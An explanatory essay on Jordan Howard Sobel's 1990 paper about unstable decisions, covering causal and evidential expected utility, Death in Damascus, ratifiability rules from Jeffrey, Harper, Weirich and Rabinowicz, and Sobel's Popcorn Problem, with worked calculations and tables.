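# Sobel on unstable decisions: must a rational act both maximize and survive being chosen?

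## Death in Damascus and the idea of a ratifiable choice, 1978 to 1983

*Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason* (1990), a paper by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, is about how a rational action reflects the agent's beliefs and preferences. Sobel asks whether the relevant beliefs and preferences are those the agent has just before acting or at the moment of acting. He also asks whether a rational action must maximize expected utility, be one for which the decision would be stable, or both. Different answers give different verdicts in cases where settling on an option gives the agent evidence that another would have been better. The best-known such case, Death in Damascus, dates from 1978.

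### Causal and evidential expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what the agent believes and values. The usual rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent does the act.

The trouble is that "if the agent does the act" is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who doesn't study because he reasons that the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks the fact that studying raises his chance of passing, which is why the probabilities have to vary with the act. They can vary because the act helps to bring a state about, or only because the act is a sign of that state. For example, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence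 that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss has no effect on the second.

Evidential expected utility weights each outcome by its probability given the news that the agent does the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × v(A & S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, P(S | A) is the probability of a state given the act, and v is the value of the outcome. Causal expected utility counts only what the agent thinks the act would bring about. If the states are all things the agent cannot influence, the act drops out of the probabilities:

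U(A) = Σ P(S) × v(A & S)

Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, compared the two quantities. V measures how welcome the news of an act would be, and U measures how well the act would serve the agent's ends. Their own formula for U used the probabilities of conditionals ("if I were to do A, S would obtain"), an idea Robert Stalnaker had suggested to David Lewis in a 1972 letter. When the agent cannot influence the states, their formula gives the same results as the one above.

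Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, separates the two. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, V is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both, so an evidential maximizer takes one. A causal maximizer reasons that the money is already there or it is not. Whatever probability q the agent gives to its being there, taking one box has a U of $1,000,000q and taking both has a U $1,000 higher, so a causal maximizer takes both.

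In Newcomb's problem, a causal maximizer at least has a settled answer. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 at every value of q, even as the agent becomes more confident that she will take both.

### The appointment in Aleppo

Gibbard and Harper took their other case from an old story. Armendt (2019) traces it in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* through Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey* to versions at least as old as the ninth century. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man buys a camel and flees overnight to Aleppo, where Death knocks at his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

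Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem by supposing that the man knows how Death works. Death fills in an appointment book weeks in advance, using highly reliable predictions. A person dies if and only if the book lists the city he is in that day. The man therefore regards being in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow as strong evidence that the book lists that city, but nothing he does now can change the entry.

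Let survival be worth 1 and death 0, and let the book be right 90% of the time whichever city he chooses. Let p be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that the entry is for Aleppo is then 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which comes to 0.1 + 0.8p. He survives in Damascus exactly when the entry is for Aleppo, and in Aleppo exactly when it is for Damascus, so:

U(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8p

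U(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8p

Suppose he begins fairly sure that he will stay, with p = 0.2. Aleppo then scores 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so he has good reason to leave. But as he notices himself preparing to leave, p rises. At p = 0.7, Aleppo scores 0.34 and Damascus 0.66, so he now has good reason to stay. Each increase of 0.1 in p lowers Aleppo's score by 0.08 and raises Damascus's by the same amount.

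The scores meet at p = 0.5, where each city is worth 0.5. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a state of belief about his own coming choice that further deliberation gives him no reason to change. Armendt notes that a man who revises his beliefs in jumps may swing between the cities on the way there, while one who revises them continuously, always towards the option that looks better, will settle at the equilibrium without swinging. Either way he arrives at a tie and must still choose a city.

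If the man is an evidential maximizer, his deliberation is stable. He has a 10% chance of living given that he is in Aleppo and the same chance given that he is in Damascus, so V stays at 0.1 for both options throughout. The options are equally bad, and he may take either.

### Richter's asymmetric version

A tie is hard to hold against causal decision theory when the cities are equally bad by any reckoning, but the case becomes more awkward for the theory if they differ a little. Armendt credits Reed Richter's *Rationality Revisited* (1984) with versions in which travel lowers utility. Suppose the journey to Aleppo lowers it by 0.1, whether or not the man survives. U(Damascus) stays the same and U(Aleppo) becomes 0.8 − 0.8p. The two now tie where 0.1 + 0.8p = 0.8 − 0.8p, at p = 0.4375, and both cities are worth 0.45.

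| Credence p that he will go to Aleppo | U(Damascus) | U(Aleppo), free journey | U(Aleppo), journey costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

The penalty for fleeing shifts the balance point but doesn't remove the instability. An evidential maximizer, however, will stay, because staying has a V of 0.1 and fleeing a V of 0. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, draws the same contrast with a table in which survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1. Harper (1986), in *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, instead makes Damascus more attractive by letting the man visit his mother if he stays, and reports that Richter took such cases to show that the evidential theory is clearly superior.

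The argument has some appeal, since paying for the camel seems pointless if Death will very probably find the man wherever he goes. A causal theorist can reply that the man does not believe this. Once he is sure that he is staying, he thinks it 90% likely that Death is coming to Damascus and nowhere else, so Aleppo is worth 0.8 to him, travel included, against 0.1 for Damascus. To stay because staying is cheaper, he would have to ignore what he now believes about where Death will be.

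Harper reproduces a second example of Richter's, with larger stakes. You and a partner each choose between two options, without influencing each other, and you are nearly certain that your partner will choose as you do. If you both take the first option, you get 10 each; if you choose differently, you get 100 each; if you both take the second, you lose 1,000 each. Richter held that you ought to take the first to avoid the heavy loss. But once you are sure you will take it, you are nearly sure your partner has too, and switching seems to offer close to 100. A causal maximizer ends up indifferent between the options, with a credence of about 0.92 that they will take the first. Harper replied that the agent should leave the choice to a chance device with set odds.

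### Jeffrey's maxim

The idea that a choice should still be rational once it has been made came from evidential decision theory, which Richard Jeffrey had given its standard form in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). According to Rabinowicz (1988), in *Ratifiability and stability*, the first edition's rule was to maximize expected desirability, Jeffrey's name for V. The system treated acts, states and outcomes as propositions and made no use of causation. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, cases like Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the most desirable act in this sense is not always the one to choose. Adopting a causal formula would have brought in the notion he had built the system to avoid. In a 1981 essay and the second edition of the book (1983), he tried instead to repair the theory without it.

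His maxim was to choose for the person you expect to be once you have chosen. Less romantically, an option is ratifiable if and only if, on the hypothesis that the agent finally chooses it, its desirability is at least as great as that of every alternative. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, put this into symbols. Write a\* for the decision to do a, and Des(b / a\*) for the desirability of doing b on the supposition of that decision. Then a is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative b:

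Des(a / a\*) ≥ Des(b / a\*)

The proposal adds only one element to the evidential theory, the decision, which is distinct from the act and comes before it. Sobel therefore called the proposal a conservative revision of that theory.

Jeffrey's own illustration was a prisoner's dilemma. If both prisoners confess, they get four years each, and if both keep silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does. But each also regards his own choice as a strong clue to the other's, so the desirability of silence is close to −1 and that of confession close to −4, and the old rule favours silence. Now suppose that a prisoner has finally decided to confess, and that his subsequent act gives him no further evidence about his partner. The decision has already made him nearly sure that the partner confesses,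 so confessing is worth about −4 and silence about −10, and he can ratify the decision. Had he decided on silence, he would be nearly sure of his partner's silence, and confessing would look better, at 0 against −1. Confession is therefore the only ratifiable option, and the evidential formula, applied after the decision, agrees with the causal one.

The argument depends on the assumption that the act adds no evidence once the decision is made. Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever might keep one prisoner from confessing, after he had decided to, would probably keep the other from confessing too. Failing to confess would then be a sign of the partner's silence, even if the prisoner had decided to confess. The figures become −1 for silence and −4 for confession, which makes silence ratifiable and confession unratifiable. Jeffrey still thought confession was the right choice.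 By the time he finished the second edition, he had conceded that the maxim succeeds in many of the troublesome cases but "alas!" not in all. Sobel doubted that van Fraassen's variant was very plausible, since it is hard to think of mishaps that would affect one prisoner only when they affected the other. He based his own objection to ratifiability on a different case.

### The causal test

The idea survived the failure of the repair, because causal theorists had a use for it. Jeffrey had defined ratifiability in words only, as Halpern noted in *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts* (2018), and later writers have mostly worked with a formal definition that Harper gave in 1984. In Skyrms's notation, A is ratifiable if and only if, for every alternative B:

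U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A)

U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities of the states given A. It is the value someone would give B if he had just learned that he was doing A. This version doesn't require a decision separate from the act, or slips between deciding and acting. Skyrms observes that in the simplest model of deliberation, an agent picks a ratifiable act, does it, and updates on having done it. The act then has the highest causal expected utility by the agent's new beliefs.

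In Newcomb's problem with the 90% accurate predictor, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who learns that he is taking both boxes values that choice at $101,000 and taking one box at $100,000. An agent who learns that he is taking one box values that choice at $900,000 and taking both at $901,000.

Some problems have more than one ratifiable option. In Skyrms's Nice Demon case, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged the rewards accordingly. If the prediction is correct, the agent receives 1 for the first act or 2 for the second; otherwise the agent receives nothing. An agent who is certain that the demon is right can ratify either act, since switching would bring nothing. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the demon predicted the first act, U is 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second, although V is 1 and 2. An agent who uses ratifiability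 as a test therefore needs a further rule, such as maximizing, to choose between the two acts.

Neither option is ratifiable in Death in Damascus. If the man learns that he is going to Aleppo, p is 1, and Aleppo is worth 0.1 to him while Damascus is worth 0.9. If he learns that he is staying, p is 0 and the values are swapped. Adding a travel cost of 0.1 doesn't make either option ratifiable, since Aleppo would still be worth 0.8 to him if he knew he was staying. The cost would have to reach 0.8, most of the value of his life, before he could ratify staying.

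On Jeffrey's original, evidential test, the result depends on whether Death's predictions take mishaps into account. Suppose the man decides on Aleppo, but his camel goes lame and he has to stay in Damascus. If Death predicts only the man's decisions, the book's entry is probably for Aleppo, so Damascus would be worth 0.9 and he cannot ratify the decision to leave. If Death also predicts mishaps, the entry is probably for whichever city the man ends up in. Both cities are then worth 0.1 whatever he has decided, and with no travel cost he can ratify either one. In Gibbard and Harper's story the book predicts where a person will be, which perhaps favours the second reading but does not settle the point.

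The causal test has no such gap, and it shows why the timing of belief matters. Suppose again that the man is fairly sure he will stay, with p = 0.2, but he goes to Aleppo. Going had the higher causal expected utility by the beliefs he held beforehand, 0.74 against 0.26 for staying. But it has the lower one by the beliefs he holds as he leaves, 0.1 against 0.9.

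## Rules proposed for unstable choices, 1985 to 1988

Decision theorists in the mid-1980s disagreed about whether a choice is open to objection if the agent will think it a mistake as soon as he has made it. William Harper held that it is, and ruled out any option an agent could not ratify. Paul Weirich thought that an agent may sometimes choose such an option, and Wlodzimierz Rabinowicz came to think that ratifiability was irrelevant.

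### Harper's rule and the coin toss

Under Harper's rule, the agent discards every option that is not causally ratifiable. From the rest, he takes the one with the highest causal expected utility, given his beliefs at the last moment of deliberation. Harper admitted that the restriction was radical, since the best option by those beliefs may be one the agent has discarded. He defended it by arguing that an agent who commits to an unratifiable option immediately gains evidence that the commitment is irrational.

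In Death in Damascus this would leave the man with no option to choose, so Harper added mixed options, such as tossing a fair coin to pick a city. Harper assumed that Death can predict the decision to toss but not how the coin will land. If the man decides to toss, he can average the beliefs he would have after choosing each city, which makes his credence that the book lists Aleppo 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Going to Aleppo, staying in Damascus and tossing the coin are then each worth 0.5 to him. No option is worth more than tossing, so he can ratify it.

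He could not ratify tossing a coin that favours Aleppo. If the coin has a 0.7 chance of sending him there, his credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.66, so he would do better simply to stay.

The fair coin also raises his chance of survival from 10% to 50%, but only if Death cannot foresee how it lands. Harper added that the man may not need a coin, because if he has reasoned his way to the deliberational equilibrium and then has to choose on a whim, he is himself a chance device with even odds.

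Harper kept the odds at 50-50 even when the man has a small reason to stay in Damascus. With death at −100, a reprieve at 0 and 5 points for visiting his mother in Damascus, an even mix guarantees an expected value of −47.5 wherever Death goes. That makes it the safest strategy against an opponent, but the man cannot ratify it if he forms his beliefs by averaging. Once he had decided to toss a fair coin, he would think Death equally likely to be in either city and value staying at −45, which is better than the mix's −47.5. If Death predicts perfectly, the mix he could ratify gives Damascus a probability of 0.525.

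Halpern later proved that a ratifiable option always exists under two conditions. Mixing must carry no penalty, and the decision to mix must provide no evidence beyond the average of the evidence the separate acts would provide. To show why the second condition matters, he described a predictor who puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, it expects the agent not to take. If it expects the agent to randomize, it puts the money in the red box. An agent who decides to randomize would then rather take the red box outright, but if he decides on the red box, he expects the money to be in the blue box.

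Harper called cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and was content for causal decision theory to recommend nothing in them. Halpern did not think it pathological to assign a penalty to randomizing, since it takes mental effort. In 2021 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagined that Death has a sister who kills anyone still undecided, so that even remaining at the equilibrium is fatal. It is hard to be as relaxed about such cases as Harper was, because someone who cannot randomize will still end up in one city or the other and wants to know which to choose.

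### Weirich's objections

Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, assumed that thinking takes no time, that the agent is certain of the predictor's accuracy and that he cannot randomize. In Skyrms's Nice Demon, one of Weirich's examples, the agent can ratify both the first act, which pays 1, and the second, which pays 2. Under Harper's rule he compares them using his beliefs at the last moment, so he takes the first whenever he is more than two thirds sure that the demon predicted it. But if he took the second, he would learn that the demon had predicted it, and he would collect 2. Weirich objected that last-moment utilities are out of date once the agent has decided, because they leave out what he learns from deciding.

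Weirich allowed that Harper's verdict might be plausible for agents who need time to think. A causal theorist can go further, because an agent who is 90% sure that the demon has provided for the first act thinks the second will probably bring nothing, and choosing it can't change that. Weirich relied on the intuition that the second act is the rational one, and anyone who doesn't share it has little reason to give up Harper's rule here.

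His other objection concerned cases where the agent cannot mix. In Skyrms's Shell Game, the agent keeps whatever is under the shell he picks, and a predictor has arranged the money as follows:

| | Shell 1 predicted | Shell 2 predicted | Shell 3 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Take shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Take shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

Only shell 1 is ratifiable. An agent who learns that he is taking shell 2 would rather take shell 3, where there is $100, and one who learns that he is taking shell 3 would rather take shell 2, where there is $200. An agent who starts out thinking the three predictions equally likely values the shells at about $0.03, $70 and $40. Without mixed options, Harper's rule requires him to take shell 1, which gives him ten cents.

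Harper had seen the problem and thought mixing solved it. If the agent takes shell 2 with probability 2/3 and shell 3 with probability 1/3, and averages his beliefs accordingly, each of those shells is worth about $73.33 to him. He can ratify the mix, and it has a higher causal expected utility than shell 1 unless he is more than 99.86% sure that the predictor expected shell 1. Weirich gave the ratifiable mix even odds because he assumed a predictor who adjusts to the mix and cares only about being right. He accepted that such a mix saves Harper's rule when one is available, but thought the agent should take shell 3 when none is.

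### Weirich's own rule

Weirich thought an agent aims both to get the best consequences from the situation he is in and to have the best life overall, including the circumstances that go with his choice. The first aim takes priority, but pursuing it is pointless when every choice would make him prefer another. A man in Damascus who would rather be in Aleppo if he stays, and rather be in Damascus if he leaves, gains nothing by always preferring the other city.

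Weirich defined a path of weak improvement as a series of options in which each is at least as good as the previous one, supposing the agent chooses the previous one. Option B opposes option A if B has higher causal expected utility than A, supposing the agent chooses A, and no such path leads from B back to A. Under Weirich's rule, the agent considers only unopposed options and takes the one with the highest expected utility, supposing he chooses it.

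All three shells survive. Shell 3 looks better to someone who is taking shell 2, but a path leads straight back to shell 2. No other shell looks better to someone who is taking shell 1. Shells 1, 2 and 3 are worth $0.10, $10 and $20 on the supposition that the agent takes them, so he takes shell 3. In the Nice Demon case he takes the second act. In Death in Damascus both cities survive, and the man stays if travel is costly.

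An evidential maximizer would make the same choices, since in these problems an option's worth on the supposition that one chooses it is its evidential expected utility. The rules differ in Newcomb's problem. For an agent who takes one box, taking both would be worth $1,000 more, and no path leads back from both boxes to one, because an agent who takes both does not want to take only one. Taking both boxes therefore opposes taking one, and Weirich's agent takes both.

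Unlike Harper's rule without mixed options, Weirich's always leaves something to choose when the number of options is finite. To see why, we can start with any option and keep moving to one that opposes the current option, as long as there is one. By the definition of opposing, the new option never has a path back to the one just left. It therefore has no path to any earlier option either, because that path could be extended along the steps already taken to reach the one just left. So no earlier option can oppose a later one, and the series never repeats. Since there are finitely many options, the series must end with one that nothing opposes.

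The price of this guarantee is that the rule can recommend an act that is worse than another whatever the state of the world. Rabinowicz pointed out the conflict with dominance in *Stable and Retrievable Options* (1989). Three options and an infallible predictor are enough to produce it:

| | A predicted | B predicted | C predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Choose B | 11 | 1 | 6 |
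| Choose C | 0 | 2 | 4 |

B pays 1 more than A in every column. If A and B were the only options, this would be a small version of Newcomb's problem, and B would oppose A. But with C available, an agent who is choosing B would do better with C, and one who is choosing C would do better with A, so there is a path from B back to A and nothing opposes A any longer. Since A is also worth 10 to someone who chooses it, compared with 1 for B and 4 for C, Weirich's agent takes A. The presence of C does not seem to justify giving up the extra 1 from B. Rabinowicz showed that a somewhat stronger stability requirement avoids this result, but he thought that any such requirement had other faults.

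### Rabinowicz's case against stability

Rabinowicz (1985), in *Om ratifikationismen*, a Swedish article on Jeffrey's maxim, imagined two travellers who want to meet. Each has reached a fork and can go left, straight on or right. They meet if both go straight on, or if one goes left and the other right. The straight road has a heavy toll, and the left road is a little more comfortable than the right. They cannot communicate or toss coins. They are also psychological twins, who have nearly always made the same choice at such forks, usually left. The values for one of them are:

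| | Twin goes left | Twin goes straight on | Twin goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Go straight on | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Go right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the traveller thinks it 70% likely that his twin will go left, 10% that he will go straight on along the toll road and 20% that he will go right. Going right is then worth 0.7 to him, against 0.3 for left and −0.4 for straight on. Suppose he also thinks it 90% likely that his twin will do whatever he decides to do. If he decides to go right, he will expect his twin to go right too and will wish he were going left. Deciding to go left will likewise make him wish he were going right. Only the toll road is ratifiable, because once he has decided on it, it is worth 0.4 to him and neither of the other roads is worth more than 0.2.

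Rabinowicz thought the traveller should go right, and answered two objections. One was that if both twins follow this advice they will miss each other, whereas both would be better off on the toll road. He replied that ratifiability leads to the same kind of result in the prisoner's dilemma, where both prisoners confess and do worse than if they had kept silent, and that Jeffrey did not count this against ratifiability.

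The other objection applied Harper's worry to a different case. A traveller who decides to go right will then have good reason to believe that he's making a mistake. Rabinowicz replied that the traveller, before he chooses, thinks his twin is going left and knows that his own choice can't affect this. He therefore thinks the belief he would have after deciding would be justified but false, and Rabinowicz asked why that belief should guide him now.

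The question is a good one, but the traveller's present belief is not very secure either. Because the twins are so alike, he can think it 70% likely that his twin will go left only if he is at least 75% sure that he will go left himself. Rabinowicz advises him to go right. If he accepts this advice and notices that he has, he can no longer be so sure that he will go left, and he loses much of his reason to expect his twin to go left. The advice is sound for a traveller who expects to act against it. This need not be a fatal objection, since Weirich too held that a decision rule should apply to agents who are certain they will choose irrationally. But it means the example works best for someone who has not followed his deliberation to the end.

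In 1985 Rabinowicz thought that stability should carry some weight in a decision, but not decisive weight. By 1988 Rabinowicz held that stability provides no reason for or against an option. The argument from false beliefs already supports the later view. If the traveller has no reason to be guided by a belief he takes to be false, it is unclear why stability should give him even a weak reason.

In *Stable and Retrievable Options* Rabinowicz described attention to stability as "wishful acting". He also objected that it means treating acts with identical results differently. Suppose two equally good roads lead to Aleppo. Death usually foresees who will take the southern road, but mistakes people who take the northern road for people who are staying in Damascus. Whatever Death's book says, the man's fate in Aleppo is the same by either road. Yet he can ratify taking the northern road, because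 taking it is a sign that Death will be in Damascus, and he cannot ratify taking the southern road. Rabinowicz held that the two journeys are equally choiceworthy, and that a man who prefers the northern road because he could ratify it is choosing it for what it would be a sign of.

Evidential theorists will not mind this, since they think signs matter, but it is more awkward for Harper, who had adopted ratifiability as part of a causal theory.

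### The Popcorn Problem

Sobel was attacking the evidential form of ratifiability in the same years. In his Popcorn Problem, a man in a cinema badly wants popcorn, but he is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out, and he has decided not to go for any. He is also nearly sure that the word "POPCORN!!!" flashes on the screen, too fast for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when there is popcorn. He believes he is highly suggestible, and is nearly sure that he will change his mind and go if and only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be a near-certain sign that there is popcorn.

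Sobel described the values and probabilities only roughly, so the numbers here are illustrative. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. The man's credence is 0.05 that there is popcorn, 0.04 that he will go, and 0.95 that there is popcorn given that he goes. The probability of popcorn given that he stays is then (0.05 − 0.04 × 0.95) / 0.96 = 0.0125.

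An evidential maximizer will go, because going has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9 and staying has one of 0.0125 × (−5), or about −0.06. A causal maximizer uses the 5% credence for both acts. Going is then worth 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 10 = −9 and staying is worth 0.05 × (−5) = −0.25, so he stays. Sobel thought staying was plainly right, since the man is nearly certain that there is no popcorn.

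In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the prediction. Sobel chose the popcorn case because neither act dominates: going is better if there is popcorn and worse if there is none. He suspected that people would never have tried to repair evidential theory in the ways they did if they had looked at such problems from the start.

Jeffrey's maxim doesn't help, given a natural assumption about how the man might fail to carry out his decision. Suppose he decides to go. If he then fails to, the cause will be something like a stroke, which has nothing to do with the popcorn supply, so he will still be nearly sure that there is popcorn. Now suppose he decides to stay. If he goes after all, the likely explanation is that the signal overcame his decision, and that means there is popcorn. If the probabilities carry over from the original problem, the values are:

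| Evidential expected utility | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to go | 9 | −4.75 |
| Supposing a decision to stay | 9 | −0.06 |

Going is better in both rows, so it is evidentially ratifiable and staying is not. Van Fraassen's version of the prisoner's dilemma had produced a similar failure, but it required mishaps that affect both prisoners together, while Sobel's example requires only ordinary accidents and a suggestible man.

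Ellery Eells defended evidential theory in a different way, without replacing its rule. He argued that an agent who keeps track of his own beliefs, desires and inclinations, and recalculates as they change, will eventually know enough about what is moving him that the act gives him no further evidence about states it doesn't influence. The two kinds of expected utility will then agree. Sobel replied that agreement isn't enough. In the Popcorn Problem, going has the higher evidential expected utility at the first calculation. A man who knows that he maximizes evidential expected utility becomes more confident that he will go, and hence that there is popcorn. By the time the act carries no further evidence, he is nearly sure there is popcorn, though he has learned nothing about the vendor, and going now has the higher causal expected utility too.

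According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1989 reply, Eells argued that the Popcorn Problem was not a genuine counterexample to evidential theory or to his account of deliberation. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists among the premises of his general defence that a rational agent's choices depend only on his beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. The signal must then work through something the man could notice, such as a sudden craving. If he notices no craving, he should conclude that there was probably no signal, and going will no longer be good news. He should also not mistake an inclination produced by his own calculations for one produced by the screen.

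This is a reasonable defence of an agent who knows his own mind that well. It works less well for the man in Sobel's story, who believes that the signal can move him without his noticing. Sobel (1991) thought the defence failed even for ideal agents. In *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, he argued that ideal evidential and causal maximizers would still act differently in some problems where no act dominates. They would also hope for different things in some cases where the act is someone else's, or where there is no act at all. He thought this relevant because a good theory of rational choice should perhaps fit smoothly into a theory of what it is rational to want to be true. Skyrms also doubted that evidential and causal theories must agree at the moment of action, though he accepted another version of ratificationism.

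## Sobel's 1990 paper: which beliefs count, and must the decision be stable?

Sobel rejected ratifiability as a repair for evidential theory, but at the end of his 1986 paper he thanked defenders of the idea for drawing attention to stable and ratifiable decisions, which he expected to be of lasting interest. *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason* is about how much such decisions matter to the rationality of an action. In its three parts, Sobel compares several positions, comments on arguments against the one he favours, and then restates and elaborates that position. The paper became chapter 11 of *Taking Chances* (Sobel 1994), a collection of his essays on rational choice.

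### Timing and stability

Sobel distinguished the beliefs and preferences an agent has just before an action from those he has at the time of the action. Usually the difference is negligible. Someone who decides to make tea learns that he is making tea, but this gives him no evidence about whether there is milk. In unstable cases the difference matters a great deal, because the choice is evidence about something the agent cares about.

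He also distinguished actions that maximize expected utility from actions for which a decision "would" be stable. The "would" lets us apply the test to things people do intentionally without having decided to do them. If the man in the Popcorn Problem decided to stay and the signal then moved him to go, Sobel thought he would be going intentionally and would know what he was doing, but would not be acting on a decision. We can still ask whether a decision to go would have been stable.

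There are arguments for both times. Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, takes the relevant beliefs to be those the agent has before choosing, and cites Sobel's paper for the distinction. On Mullen's view, decision theory places an obligation on an agent when she faces the choice and has not yet acted. Beliefs she will acquire only by choosing cannot help her work out what she ought to do. But the beliefs she has as she acts rest on more evidence, since she now also knows what she is doing. The man who flees Damascus also has all night on a camel in which he could turn back. It would be odd to call his journey rational because of what he believed before he set out, if he has thought it a mistake ever since.

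### Sobel's causal conditional

Sobel generally defined causal expected utility as a sum over possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be:

U(A) = Σ Cr(A □→ w) × V(w)

Cr is the agent's credence and V(w) is the value of world w. The box and arrow stand for a special conditional that Sobel called "causal" or "practical". Schwarz (2021), in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, gives its definition: A □→ B is true if and only if either

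1. B is already true and would still be true if the agent did A, or
2. B is false, but doing A would cause it to be true.

Suppose the book lists Aleppo and the man is going to stay in Damascus. If he went to Aleppo instead, the book would still list Aleppo (clause 1), and he would die because he had gone there (clause 2).

For the Damascus case we need only four worlds, one for each combination of city and entry. If the man stayed, he would survive exactly when the book lists Aleppo. When he is 20% sure that he will leave, his credence that the book lists Aleppo is 0.26, so staying has a causal expected utility of 0.26. The simpler formula, which averages over states, gives the same value. In 1989 Sobel proved two theorems about when we can use circumstances, such as the entry in the book, instead of whole worlds. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, one theorem holds only for circumstances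 of a certain kind and the other is unrestricted.

Schwarz objects to the causal restriction in clause 2. A world includes its entire past, which nothing the man does now could cause. If we read the clause strictly, A □→ w is true only when the agent actually does A and w is the actual world. An act the agent does not expect to do then scores close to zero, however good it would be. In Schwarz's example, someone can take either $0.50 or $1.00 and is 90% sure he will take the $0.50. The smaller sum would score 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45 and the larger one 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.10. In Damascus, the same reading would give 0.08 for staying and 0.02 for leaving, where the usual calculation gives 0.26 and 0.74.

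Sobel cannot have meant that. If a whole world can count as a consequence of an act whenever it would come about if the agent did the act, the restriction makes no difference and the formula agrees with Gibbard and Harper's. Schwarz suspects that Sobel mentioned causation only to clarify which ordinary conditional he had in mind, and did not realize that he was strengthening it. This seems the fairest reading, and it does not change the numbers in the unstable cases. In his obituary of Sobel, *In memoriam*, Rabinowicz (2010) still considered Sobel's version of causal decision theory unsurpassed.

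Sobel recognized that the formula needs extending when it is a matter of chance what would happen if the agent did A. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from long ago*, a contribution to a volume in Sobel's honour, extends it in two steps. The first calculates the option's utility in each world as a weighted sum. The second averages these utilities, weighting each by the agent's credence in that world.

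### Maximizing at the time of action

Sobel's two distinctions seem to allow at least four positions, since an agent might either maximize or be stable, judged by either earlier or later beliefs. But under ordinary assumptions, some of these positions coincide.

Suppose an agent does A and is certain, as he does it, that he is doing it. He has learned nothing else since he finished deliberating, and his values are the same. Let Cr be his credences just before acting and Cr′ his credences at the time. Then for every state S that he cannot influence:

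Cr′(S) = Cr(S | A)

The causal expected utility of any option B, by the beliefs he has as he acts, is therefore:

U′(B) = Σ Cr′(S) × v(B & S) = Σ Cr(S | A) × v(B & S) = U(B | A)

So A maximizes by these beliefs if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, which is the definition of causal ratifiability. A theorist who says that an agent should maximize by only the beliefs he has at the time of action has therefore adopted a stability requirement, even if he doesn't call it one. The three main positions are then that a rational act must maximize by the agent's earlier beliefs, that it must be causally ratifiable, and that it must meet both conditions.

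The equivalence fails if the agent learns something else between deciding and acting. Suppose the man decides on Aleppo, which raises his credence that the book lists Aleppo to 0.9. At the gate, a traveller tells him that Death is on the road to Damascus. He thinks this report is 20 times as likely if the book lists Damascus as if it lists Aleppo, so his credence that it lists Aleppo falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 20), or about 0.31. Going to Aleppo maximizes by the beliefs he has as he leaves, with 0.69 for Aleppo against 0.31 for Damascus. But going to Aleppo was not ratifiable by the beliefs he had while deliberating.

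It also fails if he isn't certain what he is doing. If he sets off only 50% sure that he will end up in Aleppo, each city is worth 0.5, so going to Aleppo maximizes, although he could not ratify it. Preferences can change too, which is perhaps why Sobel mentioned them alongside beliefs. Someone who discovers as he mounts the camel that he hates riding may no longer want what he wanted a minute earlier.

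### Death and the popcorn vendor

The Damascus and popcorn cases show how far maximizing beforehand and being ratifiable can differ. The table below again assumes that the man in Damascus is 20% sure he will leave and the man in the cinema is 5% sure there is popcorn. Each cell compares the act's causal expected utility with that of its alternative.

| Act | By beliefs just before acting | By beliefs given that he chooses it |
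|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0.74 against 0.26: passes | 0.10 against 0.90: fails |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.26 against 0.74: fails | 0.10 against 0.90: fails |
| Go for popcorn | −9 against −0.25: fails | 9 against −4.75: passes |
| Stay in the seat | −0.25 against −9: passes | −0.06 against −9.75: passes |

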